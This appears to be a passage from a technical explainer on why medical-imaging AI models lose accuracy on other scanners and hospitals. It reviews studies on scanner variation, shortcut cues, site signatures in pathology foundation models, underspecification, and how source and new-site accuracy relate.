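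In eleven of the thirteen rows, the change is smaller than the standard deviation of at least one of the two scores. The averages over ten runs are more certain than any single run, but the small changes may still be noise. The ranking of MRI, X-ray and CT is also uncertain. Without the prostate dataset, the mean change for MRI would be −0.034, which is smaller than the change for X-ray. The X-ray figure comes from a single dataset.

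Guo and colleagues suggest that CT did best because its settings are more standardised. They can't confirm this, partly because manufacturers keep their image processing secret. The patients also differed between the two groups. The prostate scans came from three Dutch centres, and if the centres used scanners from different manufacturers, the comparison also reflects differences in their patients and ways of working. Adding random noise to the training images, a simple remedy, did not improve performance on the other manufacturer's images.

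### The same tissue on several scanners

To measure the effect of the scanner alone, researchers have to scan the same tissue on different machines. In *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data*, Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) used scans of twelve people, each scanned twice on each of three Siemens MRI scanners in one day. Their network rates the shrinkage of a part of the brain from 0 to 4. The ratings hardly changed between two scans on the same machine, or between the two 1.5-tesla machines, but for some people the ratings were clearly different on the 3-tesla machine.

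Repeating a scan is much easier with glass slides than with patients. A laboratory can put the same slide through many scanners while the patient, the tissue, the stain and the correct diagnosis all stay the same. If the model's answer changes, the scanning must be the reason. This test leaves out differences in how laboratories cut and stain tissue, so it measures only part of the effect of moving a model to another hospital.

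Ryu, Song and colleagues (*SCORPION*, 2025) scanned 48 slides on five scanners and took ten matching regions from each slide, giving 480 regions and 2,400 images. They first compared the images using a network trained on everyday photographs. When they plotted the network's features for all the images together, images from the five scanners overlapped heavily. When they instead plotted how far each image's features were from those of the Aperio AT2 image of the same tissue, the scanners formed clearly separate groups, because this removed the differences between tissues that had hidden the differences between scanners.

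They then trained a network to outline cancer, the supporting tissue around it and background. They compared its outlines of the same tissue on two scanners using the Dice score, which is twice the area that both outlines cover divided by the sum of their areas. The score ranges from 0 for outlines that don't overlap to 100% for identical ones. The average over all ten pairs of scanners was 84.9%, and the worst pair scored 75.6%. If two outlines have the same area, a score of 75.6% means about a quarter of each lies outside the other.

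The Dice score here measures how consistent the network's outputs are, and consistent outputs can still be wrong. A network that labelled everything as background, for example, would be perfectly consistent. Ryu and colleagues trained the network to give the same answer for an image and a copy with altered colours. As they gave more weight to consistency, it kept rising, but beyond a certain point the outlines got worse.

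Carloni and colleagues ran a similar test on five pathology foundation models. The task was to predict from a slide whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which determines whether certain drugs will work. They trained a small classifier on top of each foundation model and tested it on 224 specimens, each scanned on six scanners. For every specimen, they calculated the coefficient of variation of the six raw scores,

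standard deviation of the scores / |mean of the scores|,

and averaged it over all specimens. It ranged from 0.324 for H-Optimus-0, which also predicted the mutation best, to 0.450 for GigaPath.

A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 to 88%. With a coefficient of variation of 0.4, a specimen with a mean score of 2 would typically vary between 77% and 94% depending on the scanner. But the coefficient becomes very large when the mean is close to 0. A specimen with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a coefficient of 1, even though its probability typically varies only between about 50% and 60%. A few borderline specimens could therefore account for much of the average coefficient, and that average doesn't show how many patients would have received a different result.

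Both studies come from Lunit, a medical AI company in Seoul. Carloni and colleagues point out that the problem could lead to regional differences in care, because Leica and Philips scanners are the most common in America and Hamamatsu scanners in Asia.

### Systems that kept their accuracy

Other studies that rescanned the same slides found much smaller effects. Skrede and colleagues trained a network to outline tumours and compared its outlines with a pathologist's on slides from a colorectal cancer trial, digitised with five scanners. The trial's patients came from 170 hospitals in seven countries. The mean Dice score ranged from 82.9% on the Aperio GT 450 DX to 84.6% on the Aperio AT2, one of the two scanners that had supplied the training images. This 1.7-point gap is small compared with the disagreement between pathologists. On a set of breast cancer slides, two pathologists' outlines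 had a mean Dice score of 77%. When one pathologist outlined the same slides again two years later, the new outlines scored 91% against the earlier ones.

The researchers fixed the analysis plan before testing the network and did not adjust the network afterwards, which are unusual strengths. However, one pathologist outlined all the tumours, and one laboratory in Oslo scanned nearly all the slides. The network also did well on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection that other laboratories had scanned, with a mean Dice score above 83% in all four groups.

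Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, also predicted EGFR mutations in lung cancer. On slides from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, which supplied no training data, their model had an AUC of 0.870 on a Philips scanner, 0.877 on an Aperio and 0.884 on a Pramana. The figures come from slightly different sets of slides, because some slides failed to scan on the Aperio and the Pramana.

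Campanella and colleagues also compared the individual scores for the 224 slides scanned on all three machines. The correlation was 0.935 between Aperio and Pramana but only about 0.83 between Philips and either of the others. At 0.83, a straight-line fit to the scores on one scanner leaves nearly a third of the variation in the scores on the other unexplained (1 − 0.83² ≈ 0.31). The model ranked patients about equally well on each scanner, though not in quite the same order.

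In the most cautious version of the plan for using the model in a hospital, a score below 0.004 would count as negative, a score above 0.999 would count as positive, and only patients in between would need a rapid laboratory test. Campanella and colleagues chose and tested these thresholds at Memorial Sloan Kettering, on the hospital's own Aperio scanners. The same thresholds might not work on a Philips scanner, even though the AUCs are similar.

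For *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues scanned 339 prostate biopsy slides from the Kurdistan Region of Iraq on a Hamamatsu scanner, a Leica and a cheap, compact Grundium. They compared the grades, on a scale from benign to grade 5, that three models gave to the same slide on different scanners. They measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The average kappa was 0.956 for a model built for this task, and 0.905 and 0.929 for two models based on foundation models. Most disagreements were by a single grade.

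The paper's abstract gives a kappa above 0.90 for all models and pairs of scanners. That fits the averages for this scale, but on the more detailed Gleason score the two foundation models averaged 0.872 and 0.899. Nearly half the slides were benign, which probably also raised the kappas, since it is easier to agree that a slide shows no cancer than on a grade. The researchers measured agreement with pathologists only on the Hamamatsu images, where the models agreed with pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with each other.

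### What the sturdier systems had

The five slide studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| Study | Labelled training data | Part of the network trained | Output compared between scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryu and colleagues | 4,027 image patches from two scanners | all | outlines of three kinds of tissue |
| Carloni and colleagues | 1,144 slide images from two public collections | only the layers on top of a frozen foundation model | raw score |
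| Skrede and colleagues | 20,270 slide images from two scanners | all | accuracy of tumour outlines |
| Campanella and colleagues | 5,174 slide images from two scanner models | all, starting from a foundation model | AUC and individual scores |
| Muhammad Ali and colleagues | 51,247 slide images from Sweden and Norway | all in one model, only the upper layers in two | cancer grade |

The systems that did well had more training data. Images from two scanners were not enough on their own, since the network of Ryu and colleagues had them too and did not do well. Training the whole network may also help. Campanella and colleagues started from GigaPath, the foundation model with the least consistent scores in the test by Carloni and colleagues, and adapted all of it to the same task. In the prostate study, the model whose whole network was trained was the most consistent of the three. Neither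 comparison isolates the effect of training the whole network, since the amount of data or the network itself also differed.

Some of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. A raw score shows every small change, whereas a grade changes only when the score crosses a boundary, and an AUC can stay the same while individual patients change rank. If Campanella and colleagues had reported only the correlation of 0.83, their model might have seemed fragile.

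The best evidence that varied training data helps comes from brain MRI. Mårtensson and colleagues replaced some of a network's 1,568 training scans with scans from other sources, keeping the total number and the mix of ratings constant. They measured the network's agreement with a radiologist by linearly weighted kappa. When trained only on a research collection with standardised protocols, the network had a kappa of 0.70 on held-out scans from that collection, 0.67 at one new clinic and 0.34 at another, whose images had visibly different contrast. When the training set included scans from three more sources, kappa rose to 0.58 at the second clinic, stayed at 0.70 on the research collection and fell to 0.64 at the first clinic.

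The kind of scans added made a large difference. Kappa at the difficult clinic stayed at 0.33 after adding 122 scans from a second research collection with matching protocols, but rose to 0.51 after adding 318 scans from the routine work of a Stockholm memory clinic. A developer who tested the original network only at the first clinic would have concluded that it worked well elsewhere.

Developers can also train a model to be consistent across scanners. Carloni and colleagues used pairs of scans to make the features of the same specimen more alike across scanners, and the features of different specimens on the same scanner less alike. This lowered the coefficient of variation by 8% to 69%, depending on the foundation model, and slightly improved mutation prediction for all five models. The method worked better with more scanners, up to five, and sets that included two similar Leica scanners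 tended to do worst. Ryu and colleagues altered the colours artificially, so they needed no paired scans for training. Their best version raised the Dice score for the worst pair of scanners from 75.6% to 85.4% and produced somewhat more accurate outlines on their ordinary test set.

### The same scanner with other patients

A hospital can have out-of-distribution data even if it uses the same scanner model as the developer. The network of Skrede and colleagues marked no tumour in 108 of 332 images of early-stage bladder cancer slides from Stavanger, although every image contained tumour. The images came from the Aperio AT2, a scanner model used in development, in the laboratory that had scanned the training slides. The network had no such problem with breast cancer slides from the same hospital, even though it had never trained on breast cancer.

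The bladder samples came from an operation that removes tumours in small pieces, whereas the training slides typically held one large section of tissue. The network could usually detect bladder cancer when the tissue was not fragmented, missing the tumour completely in only 8 of 342 such slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Skrede and colleagues attribute the missed tumours to the small fragments and the early stage of the cancers, which gave signals too weak to pass the threshold. Lower thresholds improved the results.

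A study of tumours in the parotid, a salivary gland in front of the ear, found a similar pattern but is harder to interpret. In *Do MRI Radiomic Models Truly Generalize?*, Benyoucef, Goubet and colleagues (2026) tested published models that classify these tumours from radiomic features, which are measurements of brightness, shape and texture. OC Academy's summary of the study, *Are MRI Radiomic Models Reliable for Parotid Lesions?* (2026), says the original studies had reported AUCs above 0.90 for the six models. On 133 new patients from a single hospital, most of the models scored between 0.52 and 0.63.

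The mix of scanners in the hospital's test data doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers applied ComBat, a statistical correction that aligns the features from different scanners, and it did not help. Results were also poor among the 58 patients scanned on one machine. But that machine may have differed from the scanners used in the original studies, which could still explain the poor results. The original AUCs may also have been too high because the models had overfitted.

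Other radiomic models have failed in a similar way. *A Multi-Center, Multi-Vendor Study to Evaluate the Generalizability of a Radiomics Model* tested models that distinguish high-grade from low-grade prostate cancer, using data from 107 patients at three Dutch centres. Single-centre models had a mean AUC of 0.75 on data from their own centre and 0.54 on outside data. Corrections may work better if the developer makes them before building the model. In *Post processing steps improve generalisability and robustness*, an MRI model had an AUC of 0.52 on external data. The AUC rose to 0.73 when the researchers aligned the data, kept only stable features and removed redundant ones before building the model. They made all three changes together, so the gain can't be credited to the alignment alone.

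Conversely, data from unfamiliar hospitals can be close to in-distribution. When Mårtensson and colleagues tested their network on the second research collection without training on it, kappa was 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.70 on held-out scans from the source. The scans came from six European sites, but those sites had deliberately matched their protocols to the source's, and the patients had the same disease. According to the liver cancer review, hospitals may also share such conventions without planning to. If they do, a good result at a second hospital is little evidence of how the model will perform at a third with different settings.

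## How a model can score well for reasons that do not carry over

A classifier can lose accuracy on scanner B because tumours look different there, or because its answers on scanner A depended on something else that happened to correlate with tumours on that scanner.

### Two cues on scanner A

Suppose that images from scanner A contain two cues, each of which correctly indicates whether a patient has a tumour in 95% of cases. One is a lesion cue, the visible texture of the tumour. The other is a protocol mark, a small label that technicians add to the corner of the image when they scan someone for suspected cancer. The hospital with scanner B uses the mark for something else, so there it matches the diagnosis only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

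One model uses only the lesion cue and another uses only the mark. In the last row of the table, the tumours are harder to see, so the lesion cue is right for only 90% of patients on both scanners.

| Model | Accuracy on scanner A | Accuracy on scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol mark | 95% | 50% |
| Lesion cue, 95% reliable | 95% | 95% |
| Lesion cue, 90% reliable | 90% | 90% |

In the first version of the example, the test on scanner A can't distinguish the two models. In the second, it ranks them in the wrong order, and a developer who picks the higher score gets the model that is 40 points worse on scanner B.

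A real network would probably combine the cues, but this may not help. If the two cues err independently and half the patients have a tumour, the best weight for each cue on scanner A is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 for the lesion cue and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for the mark. Because the mark has the larger weight, it decides the answer whenever the cues disagree, so the combined model gives the same answers as the model that uses only the mark. The combined model is also overconfident on scanner B. When the cues agree, it is 99.4% confident but right in only 90% of cases. When they disagree, it is 68% confident but right in only 10%.

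Machine-learning researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue like the mark, which predicts the label at the source but has no stable connection to the label elsewhere.

### Why training picks up shortcuts

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its average error on the training images. Any feature that predicts the label can reduce this error, whether it is a tumour or a printed marking in the corner of the image. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which cars appear in cities and birds in nature. A network can classify most of them by the background alone, and will then fail on a bird in a street. The photographs don't show whether the labels refer to the objects or the backgrounds, so somebody who knows the task has to supply that information.

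The held-out test set can reveal overfitting but not this problem, because its images also come from scanner A and the mark matches the diagnosis in them just as often.

A developer who knows about the mark can still find the problem on scanner A by checking the 50 of the 1,000 test patients for whom the mark contradicts the diagnosis. The model that uses only the mark gets all 50 wrong, while a lesion model with 90% accuracy should get about 45 right. A developer who has never noticed the mark has no reason to check those patients separately.

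### Pneumonia and the hospital

A well-known medical example is a study of chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 images from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained a network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai together, split by patient, and obtained these AUCs:

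| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The pooled AUC is far higher than the AUC at either hospital. It is based on pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. Going by the overall pneumonia rates, the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH in roughly 73% of these pairs. A model can rank those 73% correctly just by recognising the hospital. When the researchers ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, they got an AUC of 0.861.

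A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that radiographers place in the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

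Zech and colleagues then tested whether a bigger difference in pneumonia rates would make the network rely more on the hospital. They put together five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only its distribution between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on pooled test images | AUC in Indiana |
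|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the rates became more unequal, the score rose at the source and fell in Indiana, much as in the two-cue example. The Indiana scores are rather uncertain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for the balanced dataset (0.645 to 0.819) and the most unequal Mount Sinai one (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. However, the gap between the source and Indiana scores was statistically significant for all four unequal datasets and negligible for the balanced one.

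The 0.931 figure was misleading, but training on both hospitals was not necessarily a mistake. In the first experiment, the network trained on both had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 for the network trained on NIH alone and 0.756 for the one trained on Mount Sinai alone, although those differences are within the margin of error.

The tumour classifier's training images all come from scanner A, so the scanner's signature can't be a shortcut, because it is the same for tumour patients and healthy ones. But shortcuts can still arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored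 the emergency department's images with inverted colours. The researchers only discovered this when they looked through the images.

### Site signatures in tumour slides

Tumour slides also carry traces of the hospital that supplied them. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied slides of six types of cancer from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas. A network identified the submitting hospital with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network that used only clinical information such as age, ancestry and tumour stage averaged 0.623. The first network therefore probably relied mostly on how the hospitals prepared and scanned the tissue, rather than on differences between their patients. After standard colour correction, the average AUC was still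 over 0.85.

The researchers then measured how much these signatures inflate other scores. They trained networks to predict 58 features of the patients and tumours. They compared ordinary cross-validation with preserved-site cross-validation, in which all of a hospital's slides stay in the same part and an algorithm groups the hospitals so that each part has a similar share of patients with the feature. These are some of the AUCs:

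| Feature | Ordinary cross-validation | Preserved-site cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mucinous type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

The average drop over all 58 features was 0.069. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUC when the hospitals stayed separate, and 20 were no longer detectable. Features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as the grade of head and neck tumours, were mostly unaffected.

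Some of the drops may have other causes. Howard and colleagues point out that a few of the mutations were rare, so their scores could have changed by chance. Some of the colorectal features were also hard to spread evenly between the groups of hospitals.

A network can encode where a slide came from without medical training. In *Biased data, biased AI*, features from a network pretrained on images of non-medical objects were enough to identify a slide's source among more than 140 institutions with 70% accuracy. Features from a network of the same design, trained to classify cancers on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, raised the accuracy to more than 86%. The second network may have learned to use the site as a clue to the diagnosis, or it may have learned to represent tissue in more detail.

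### What pathology foundation models encode

Training on very large and varied collections of slides does not necessarily make pathology foundation models less sensitive to differences in staining or scanning. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. These models mostly learn without diagnoses, through methods designed to capture any difference between images, whether it comes from the tissue or from the staining or scanning.

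An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025), measured the effect in ten foundation models. The researchers selected 2,000 tissue patches, covering five cancer types from five medical centres, and trained simple classifiers on each model's features to predict either the centre or the cancer type. The classifiers got the centre right for 93% to 99% of patches, but the cancer type for only 69% to 83%.

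The researchers also defined a robustness index. For each patch, they found the 50 other patches with the most similar features, and calculated over the whole dataset

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre.

An index above 1 means the features group patches more by cancer than by centre. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with an index of 1.2. Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.74, lower than its predecessor's 0.84. Yet Phikon-v2's features predicted the cancer type about as well as any other model's, so choosing a model by prediction score alone could have favoured one of the least robust.

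Kömen and colleagues extended the work to 20 models and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, the hospital an image came from could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue in the training data. Models were more robust when trained on larger and more diverse data, or on images together with text. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness.

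The hospital's signature combines the effects of patients, staining and scanner. Carloni and colleagues isolated the scanner's effect by scanning the same specimens on several machines. When they plotted the features of five foundation models, the slides grouped by scanner instead of by specimen in four of them. UNI was the exception, but its mutation predictions varied between scanners about as much as those of the other models, so the absence of scanner groups in a plot may be only weak evidence that a model's predictions are consistent across scanners.

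A foundation model can encode the hospital without the final classifier using that information. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether classifiers do use it. They took slides from two centres in each of four datasets and varied how closely the diagnosis went with the centre in the training data, while keeping the number of training slides constant. They measured this link by Cramér's V, which is 0 if the diagnosis and the centre are unrelated and 1 if the centre determines the diagnosis completely. With two equally common diagnoses and two equally large centres,

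V = 2q − 1,

where q is the share of slides for which the centre matches the diagnosis. By the same formula, the protocol mark has a V of 0.9 on scanner A and 0 on scanner B. In the experiment, V was always 0 in the test slides, so a classifier that relied on the centre would lose accuracy.

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell as V rose for most combinations of foundation model and dataset. The researchers summarised each combination by the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V. With one common method of combining patches, the average area over the four datasets ranged from 67.3 for the KAIKO model to 85.0 for CONCH, which was trained on images and text. The area doesn't show how much accuracy fell as V rose, because a model that stayed at 67% throughout would score the same as one that fell steadily from 84% to 50%.

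These experiments need slides from at least two centres, but many studies still benchmark foundation models on data from a single institution (*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, 2026).

### Underspecification

In the first version of the two-cue example, both models score 95% on scanner A, so the developer cannot use the data to choose between them. This is called underspecification, which means that many different models fit the training source equally well but differ elsewhere. In the second version, the wrong model fits the data better. Retraining the network several times might produce some models that use the lesion cue in the first version, but probably not in the second.

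D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google showed how common the problem is in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). In one experiment, they trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using the same design and training images and changing only the random seed. The networks' AUCs were nearly identical on the usual test set but varied much more on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. They found a similar pattern in networks that classified skin conditions, which differed in their accuracy on particular skin types.

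A developer normally trains one network, or keeps the best of several, and so never sees this variation. The random seed, which has no medical significance, may then determine how well the product works with a new camera.

Teney and colleagues developed a method for finding different ways to do the same task. They train several models on the same data and penalize any two that respond to the same changes in an image. A second constraint keeps the models from relying on changes that would never occur in natural images, such as variations in isolated pixels. If several models still reach the same accuracy, the data are compatible with several ways of doing the task. In one test, three models gave the same answers to most questions about photographs while relying on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, in-distribution accuracy can't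 be used to choose the model that will do best on data from other distributions.

Learned goals can be underspecified in the same way. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agents did well on new levels like these and looked as if they were seeking the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level, because getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward in training. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The mistake became much rarer when the coin was in a different place in even a small share of the training levels. *CoinRun: Solving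 Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), by Armstrong and colleagues, later reported an agent that solved the task without any new information about rewards in the changed levels.

### When a shortcut is legitimate evidence

A developer could reply that a classifier doesn't have to reach its answers the way a doctor would. If the protocol mark predicts the right answer for 95% of the patients the hospital will use the classifier on, it is legitimate evidence. Doctors also use evidence from outside the image, such as how common a disease is among their patients. Which features a network should use also depends on the task. Teney and colleagues note that preferring colour or texture over shape would be a mistake for recognising birds but sensible for traffic signs or for outlining structures in medical images.

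The reply holds if the cue stays reliable wherever the hospital uses the model. In the version of the example where the lesion cue is 90% reliable, the lesion model is 90% accurate on either scanner. The model that uses the mark has an accuracy of 95 − 45s percent, where s is the share of the hospital's patients who go through scanner B. The mark is the better choice as long as fewer than one patient in nine goes through scanner B, and a hospital that only uses scanner A would gain five percentage points of accuracy from it.

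That gain could disappear even if the scanner stays the same. The mark predicts tumours because technicians add it when a doctor already suspects cancer. If the hospital starts using the same protocol for routine check-ups, the mark will be a much weaker predictor of tumours.

Even a stable cue may be of little use to a doctor. If she ordered the scan because she suspected cancer, a classifier that relies on the mark only reflects her suspicion. Zech and colleagues give the example of portable X-ray machines, which hospitals use for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department. A network might learn that portable images are more likely to show pneumonia. If this were true in every hospital, the network's score would carry over, but the cue would not help a doctor decide which of her bedridden patients has pneumonia. Similarly, the pneumonia network's AUC of 0.931 correctly measures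 how well it ranks a mixed group of patients from NIH and Mount Sinai, but a doctor at either hospital would be ranking only her own patients, for whom the AUC was 0.733 or 0.805.

It also matters which patients the model gets wrong. The model that uses only the mark misses every tumour patient whose image lacks it, however obvious the tumour. Howard and colleagues found a real case at the University of Chicago, the only hospital in their breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry. The network mislabelled tissue from patients of European ancestry there as African more often under ordinary cross-validation than under preserved-site cross-validation. The comparison includes only 20 patients, three of them of European ancestry.

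Removing a suspected shortcut can remove real evidence too. De Jong and colleagues discuss the argument that a foundation model should encode the medical centre and that developers should correct for it later. They doubt that anyone can do this without bias, because hospitals treat different patients, so the features that reveal the centre probably overlap with those that reveal the disease. The results of Carretero and colleagues fit this view. ComBat, the statistical correction that also failed to help the parotid tumour models, lowered their summary score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, method and dataset, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points. Kömen and colleagues had more success with such corrections, which reduced but did not eliminate the risk of errors caused by the hospital. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that keeping hospitals separate in cross-validation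 can also hide a true biological association that occurs at only one hospital.

If the developer knows about the mark, they can instead choose training images in which it is equally common among tumour patients and healthy ones. Zech and colleagues did the equivalent by building a dataset in which both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate. Of their five datasets, this one gave the lowest AUC at the source hospitals and the highest in Indiana.

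## Whether a higher score at the source predicts a higher score elsewhere

A developer usually trains many versions of a classifier and keeps the one with the highest score on scanner A. This is also a sensible way to choose a classifier for scanner B if the versions that do better on A also do better on B, even though all of them may lose accuracy there. A cue such as the protocol mark reverses the order of the versions, but in many experiments on thousands of models the order hardly changed.

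### What a distance between distributions can guarantee

Learning theory offers a guarantee for any model f. If D is the source distribution and D′ is the new one, then

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where d is a distance between the two distributions. One common choice is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to the same event. The bound follows at once, because "the model is right" is such an event and its probability is the model's accuracy. If d were 0.15, a classifier with 95% accuracy on scanner A would have between 80% and 100% on scanner B.

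For real hospitals, d is often close to its maximum of 1. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital classified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays as "NIH", but only 0.02% of those from Mount Sinai. These rates differ by 99.93 percentage points, so d is at least 0.9993. A pneumonia model with 95% accuracy at one hospital could then have any accuracy at the other without violating the bound. The distance is this large because it includes every difference between the images, even those irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as the shape of a metal token. Some versions of the bound include only differences that a given family of classifiers can detect. This may not help much with neural networks, since a neural network told the two hospitals apart.

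The bound is no more useful for ranking models. Two models' source accuracies must differ by more than 2d before it guarantees that the better one is also better elsewhere. When Recht and colleagues repeated the process used to collect ImageNet, some models lost 14 points of accuracy, so d must be at least about 0.14. The bound could guarantee the order only for models more than about 28 points apart, yet the order of the models barely changed.

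### Thousands of models close to a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out images from its training source and on images from a different source. When they plotted the second accuracy against the first, the points lay close to a straight line for most of the shifts they studied.

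The plots use probit axes. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area under the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. The step from 95% to 99% is about as long as the step from 50% to 75%, which reflects how hard it is to remove the last few errors. On ordinary axes, which end at 100%, a trend that covers a wide range of accuracies tends to bend. The probit axes don't create the trend, though, since R² was already 0.98 on ordinary axes for two of the datasets.

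The line has the form

probit(new accuracy) = slope × probit(source accuracy) + offset.

These are some of the fits:

| Training images | New images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
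| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | new camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | new camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

The lines mostly ran below the diagonal, so the models lost accuracy, but by a predictable amount. On the datasets where Miller and colleagues tested this, changing the model's settings, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line. If the tumour classifier followed such a line, training on more patients from scanner A would raise its accuracy on both scanners. But two models with the same score on scanner A would have the same score on scanner B, even if one had been trained on ten times as many patients.

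Pretraining sometimes changed the line. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch, but on the wildlife photographs they followed a different one. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without further training were also off the line and closer to the diagonal, presumably because they had not adapted to the peculiarities of either test set. They still did somewhat worse on the repeated collections, which suggests that those images are also a little harder.

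### When theory predicts a line

Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical model in which a line appears. Suppose an image is a list of n numbers. Tumour images vary around an average μ and healthy ones around −μ, with random noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by its weights θ, adds them up and answers "tumour" if the sum is positive. The probit of its accuracy is

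θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖),

which is the strength of the signal along the direction of the weights, measured in units of noise.

Now suppose that scanner B multiplies the signal by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the average by a distance β in a random direction Δ. The probit of the new accuracy is

(α/γ) × (old probit) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖).

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it, so the last term shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Every classifier then lies close to the same line, with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy on scanner A has about 87.5% on scanner B, and one with 90% has about 81.5%.

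This result depends on the shift being unrelated to what the classifiers learned. A shortcut breaks that condition because the classifiers rely on the protocol mark, which changes. The noise must also keep its structure. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was only 0.44 when the noise was independent in every pixel, but 0.93 when it had the same correlations between pixels as the images. Scanners can differ in the texture of their noise as well as its strength, for example because of the reconstruction kernel in CT, so a close linear relationship may be harder to find in medical imaging.

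### Tumour patches at a new hospital

The clearest exception in the study was Camelyon17-WILDS, the lymph-node dataset. Miller and colleagues trained neural networks and simpler models on it, and those with 95% accuracy at the source scored anywhere from about 50%, equivalent to guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The R² between the two accuracies was 0.40.

Random differences between training runs explain only part of this. In *WILDS*, a standard network averaged 93.2% at the source and 70.3% at the new hospital, with standard deviations of 5.2 and 6.4 points between runs. Miller and colleagues therefore trained each model ten times and averaged the results, which should remove most of this variation. R² stayed at 0.39, so the models must also differ in more systematic ways.

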